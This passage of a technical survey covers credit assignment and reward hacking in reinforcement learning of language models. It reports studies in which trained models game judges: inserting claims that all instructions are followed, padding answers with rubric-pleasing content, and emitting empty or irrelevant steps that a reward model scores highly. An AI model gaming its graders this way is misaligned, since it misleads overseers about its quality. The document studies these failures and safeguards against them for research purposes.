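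The return has a similar problem because only the first turn's return is on the same scale as the conversation's score. The last turn gets −0.51 only because little reward is left to earn. With the exponential signal, an unrewarded turn gets 0.5 whether the conversation later succeeds or fails. On a hard task with a mean score below 0.5, training therefore reinforces every turn, even in failed conversations.

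Only the equal signal avoids this mismatch. UserRL is therefore good evidence that these ways of separating turns don't improve on equal credit, but only weak evidence against separating turns in general. The baseline can matter a great deal, since one reward in *MICA*'s experiments worked much better when it was compared only with rewards at the same turn number.

### Other reasons the studies disagree

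The turn rewards also differ in what they measure. Wei and colleagues reward a search turn for finding useful information, even if the final answer comes later, while UserRL's SearchGym and TelepathyGym give no reward for that kind of progress. Qian and colleagues point out that their exponential signal can't distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one, and that the return assumes turns closer to a reward matter more. A better way of converting scores into training updates can't recover information missing from the scores.

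More frequent rewards don't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues trained models on Sokoban with sparse and with dense rewards.

| Method | How it assigns credit | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same for every turn | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| GiGPO | Recurring states | 63.8% | 47.7% |
| PPO | Tokens, with a critic | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Turn-PPO | Turns, with a critic | 78.1% | 78.7% |
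| *VETTA* | Turns and tokens, with a critic | 84.9% | 80.7% |

Dense rewards doubled GRPO's success rate but lowered the success rates of three of the other methods. The gap between GRPO and Turn-PPO, which estimates an advantage for each complete response, shrank from 49 points to 18. This suggests that a more informative total reward can provide part of the benefit of crediting each turn separately. That would fit UserRL's results in environments such as TravelGym, where many turns earn some reward.

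Noisy scores can also make it harmful to credit each turn separately. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use tools in conversations where a judge checked each turn against a list of yes/no criteria. They used the same checks to credit whole conversations, turns, or single steps within a turn. The finer the credit, the faster the model improved at first, but the earlier and more severely its training collapsed. The model kept improving when whole conversations were credited.

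UserRL's mismatch can't explain this collapse, because *CM2* compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts. The user's messages come from a recorded conversation, so every attempt receives the same message at the same turn. Zhang and colleagues blame the remaining noise in the judge's verdicts and the simulated tools. Averaging over a conversation cancels some of this noise, and if the errors are independent, the average of nine turns has a third of the noise of a single turn. Zhang and colleagues expect finer credit to become practical with more reliable judges, but they did not test this. Their turn-level version also used only each turn's immediate reward, so ignoring a turn's effect on later turns may have contributed to the collapse.

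Nearly all of these comparisons measure success at the end of the task, which *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes as the usual practice. A higher success rate shows that a way of assigning credit helped training, but not that it gave credit to the right turns. For UserRL, a more direct test would keep the same environments and rewards but compare each turn's return with the average return at that turn. If equal credit still did as well, the mismatched baseline would no longer be a plausible explanation.

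## How models exploit graded rewards, and the safeguards

Scoring a ten-turn conversation as pass or fail takes one verdict from the judge, while applying a four-item rubric at every turn takes 40. If 5% of those 40 verdicts give undeserved credit, the average conversation contains two such mistakes. Judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, and training reinforces whatever behavior earned the extra points.

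A coarser scale gives models fewer opportunities to exploit the reward but doesn't remove them all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if any policy is allowed, only trivial rewards meet this condition, such as one that gives everything the same score. Ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes usually doesn't make a reward unhackable. In *Echo-N1*, for example, the win-or-loss reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

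Partial credit can do harm that an all-or-nothing reward avoids. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains a model to pick the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only the exact set of columns improved the selection by 2.7 points. A graded reward improved it by 0.8 points and made the complete system 1.5 points worse than before this training, perhaps because it gave credit for reasonable but incomplete selections.

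Graded rewards for conversations can go wrong in three main ways. The judge may give credit for something the response lacks, adding up turn scores may reward longer conversations, and a turn may please the user now but do harm later.

### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a case in which a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the item as satisfied. The paper calls this fault vacuous credit.

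To measure this, they took 1,000 responses that had been judged correct in training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. In one copy, it removed everything that a particular rubric item required but kept the generic statements. In the other, it removed only the generic statements. The table shows how often two judges, using the same prompt as in training, still gave credit for the item.

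| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge would have scored close to 0% in the first column. With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting sentences that didn't matter, so the policy would lose little by leaving that content out. This doesn't mean that 82% of all credit is unearned, because many of the original responses presumably deserved theirs. The exact rates depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed the required content.

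One such mistake can reverse a training update. Suppose four answers to the stent question deserve 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the last is the one that never asks for the location. GRPO should give that answer an advantage of −1.41. If the judge wrongly adds 0.3, its reward becomes 0.7 and its advantage +1.51, while the best answer's advantage drops from +1.41 to +0.30, so training reinforces the worst answer most strongly.

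When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges, the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

A policy can also learn to add text that persuades the judge to give it credit. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. A pass mark did not prevent this, since the reward in that study was already all-or-nothing. Adding two criteria that had the judge check for such tricks stopped the behaviour.

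As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each item, based on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A small second model must also answer multiple-choice questions using only the response, which is hard if the response leaves out the facts. Between stages of training, the system rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to those the policy often fails.

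On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, this raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge, depending on the model. The evidence checks account for only part of the benefit. For a 4-billion-parameter model, removing them lowered the score on the hardest HealthBench conversations by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, came within 2 points of the full method on PubMedQA for all three models, so much of the damage may come from GRPO magnifying the judge's mistakes. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

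### Keeping the answer from the judge

A judge that knows the right answer may mistakenly find it in a response that doesn't give it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a language model extracts that value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge model scores the remaining criteria, and neither model sees the image.

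The researchers tested the scoring on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The last three columns show how often the scoring gave undeserved credit to three kinds of faulty response.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
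| Correct answer visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same in all four set-ups, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the differences between them. These differences matter because training pushes the policy towards whichever faults still earn credit. Even the full method was fooled by 18% of the responses written to fool it.

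The method also stops a response from making up for a serious failure with minor successes. The reward is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more. Under this rule, the reply that ignored the father's illness in the job conversation would get 0 instead of 0.66.

Yu and colleagues compared their rubric reward with one that checked only the final answer. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with the rubric, depending on the training data. A conversation contains fewer definite values to extract, so a judge would still have to assess most of the criteria.

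### When longer conversations earn more

Reasonable scores for single turns can still create a bad incentive when they are added up. Suppose a model chats with the tenant for ten mildly pleasing turns, each scored 0.3, without getting the deposit back. In another conversation, it solves the problem in three turns scored 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Adding the scores gives the first conversation 3.0 and the second 2.3, which rewards the model more for prolonging the chat than for solving the problem.

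| How the scores are combined | Ten pleasant turns | Three useful turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If GRPO compares the two sums, it reinforces every turn of the idle conversation. Discounting reverses the ranking here, but an eleventh pleasant turn would put the idle conversation ahead again. Averaging doesn't reward extra turns, but it encourages the model to stop after one strong turn, before the problem is solved.

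Rubrics create a similar incentive within a single response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded a response for including something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. Adding a sentence can therefore gain points and rarely loses any. During training, the share of "include" items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became much longer and contained more false claims.

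### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of the step rewards with their minimum. Its experiments used maths problems and a reward model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. The reward model tended to score planning steps higher than the steps that solved the problem. When the rewards were summed, the model being trained learned to plan without ever solving anything, and the run collapsed by training step 25.

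Their method, min-form credit assignment, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's reward. Later steps get a return of 0. The table applies this to the tenant's conversation in which the model invents a law, using made-up rewards and no discounting.

| Turn | Reward | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the lease | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
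| Invents a law | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Withdraws the claim | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drafts a polite letter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives even the invented law a positive return, because good turns follow it. Taking the minimum corrects that, but it penalises the opening question just as much and gives no reward for withdrawing the claim. The minimum makes more sense in maths, where one wrong step usually spoils the answer, than in conversation, where later turns can repair a mistake.

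Cheng and colleagues trained three models with the minimum of the step rewards, with checked final answers, or with both. The combined version had known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Checked answers | Step rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
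| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best each time, although for Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of its 5-point lead over checked answers came from a single benchmark.

The minimum only delayed reward hacking. Around step 270, the model trained on step rewards alone began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored such a step highly because it couldn't take into account that no solution would follow.

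Training could collapse even when the correct answers were known. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model was producing long, repetitive responses that still reached the correct answer by training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Giving such responses a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition measure missed.

### Good now, harmful later

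A turn can earn a high score and still do harm later, as flattering replies may have done after OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The closest experiment involves video editing, with no user to please. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A judge scored each turn, and the finished edit got a separate outcome score. Training on the turn scores improved the model's tool use at first. Later, the turn scores kept rising while the model finished fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. It reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls.

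The researchers then reduced the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of a 50-update run. On the longest tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns, the final score was 0.293, compared with 0.239 with a constant weight and 0.201 without turn scores. On the three shorter kinds of task, a constant weight did worse than no turn scores. Turn scores were therefore most useful early in training, before the model had learned to exploit them.

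### Letting the outcome decide

Another safeguard is to pay for intermediate steps only if the final result is right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used this to train a judge that compares two long answers and can search for evidence first. Its reward was

reward = 1 + 0.5 × score for tool use, if the final judgement is correct

reward = 0, if the final judgement is wrong

Removing the condition, so that correct tool use was always rewarded, made the model search far too much. When only the final judgement was rewarded, the model avoided searching and its accuracy dropped. Doubling the weight of the tool score made no significant difference, so the condition mattered more than the exact weight.

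With such a condition, the ten pleasant turns would earn nothing unless they solved the tenant's problem. But a well-researched attempt that ends in a wrong judgement also earns nothing, so if every attempt in a group fails, there is again no signal. The condition also depends on an accurate check of the outcome, which for most advice would be made by another judge.

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let step rewards influence what the model tries but not what it finally learns. They first showed the danger of training only on step rewards, which came from a learned model. On an online-shopping task, the trained model's success rate rose and then fell, while its step rewards kept climbing.

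Their method alternates between two versions of the model:

- A copy trains on step rewards for three updates and then attempts some tasks.
- The program discards the step rewards from these attempts and scores them by outcome.
- The main model trains on outcomes for three updates, with one-eighth of its data taken from the copy's most successful attempts.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's success rate from 65.1% to 70.6% on the shopping task and from 69.0% to 74.7% on household tasks. Gains were generally smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, which may find enough good attempts by itself. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of step rewards, the success rate on the shopping task was 64.1%, so the step rewards seem to lead to useful new attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the method, though, because Liu and colleagues counted the main model's updates but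 not the copy's.

A simpler option is to add the two kinds of reward and tune their relative weights. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trains models to persuade over several turns, an intermediate weight on the turn rewards worked best.

### How much of the gain survives other judges

The most direct way to detect reward hacking is to have judges that took no part in training score the same responses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then scored the responses against the rubrics used in training. The table shows how much of the credit gained in training all three rejected.

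| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most new credit was therefore unearned. These figures are probably too low, because credit counted as earned if even one judge approved it. The weak judge typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement or by crediting a claim that the response only implied. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

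A better judge still can't correct a rubric that omits something important. When the three outside judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

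The science model trained with the strong judge came closer to winning half of the comparisons without the rubric, but it won only 37.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up once, and all their judges were language models, which may share preferences that people don't have.

Human ratings are the best protection against such shared preferences. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, human raters saw almost none of the last improvement that GPT-4o's scores suggested. Since human ratings are expensive, it makes sense to use them to compare the trained and untrained models.

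### Warning signs during training

A single comparison at the end of training comes too late to save the run, so developers need to follow an independent score throughout. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what this would reveal by planting known biases in a judge. The training reward was the judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen trait, such as self-praise. The researchers considered hacking to have started once the two scores had clearly separated and the trait had become common among high-scoring responses.

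Hacking occurred in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, at step 301 for a certain format and at step 478 for self-praise. Models sooner exploited traits that often appeared in good answers early in training. A few hundred steps without hacking are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

The choice of independent test also matters. After training on medical conversations with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 without the bonus and 42.8 before training. But after training on instruction-following tasks, it scored higher with the bonus than without it on Arena-Hard, a general chat test (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading Arena-Hard gives higher scores for some of the traits the bonus encourages.

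Length is the easiest warning sign to track, because a program can record it for every response. Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, but if length and reward rise steadily together, some of the responses are worth reading. In the run by Cheng and colleagues that collapsed at step 365, length and repetition rose sharply among the responses marked correct only about four steps before the collapse, so an automatic stop would have been more useful than a chart.

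Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample responses, and compare the probability the model gives those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but this difference stopped shrinking midway, within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. Developers could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training. But it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things.
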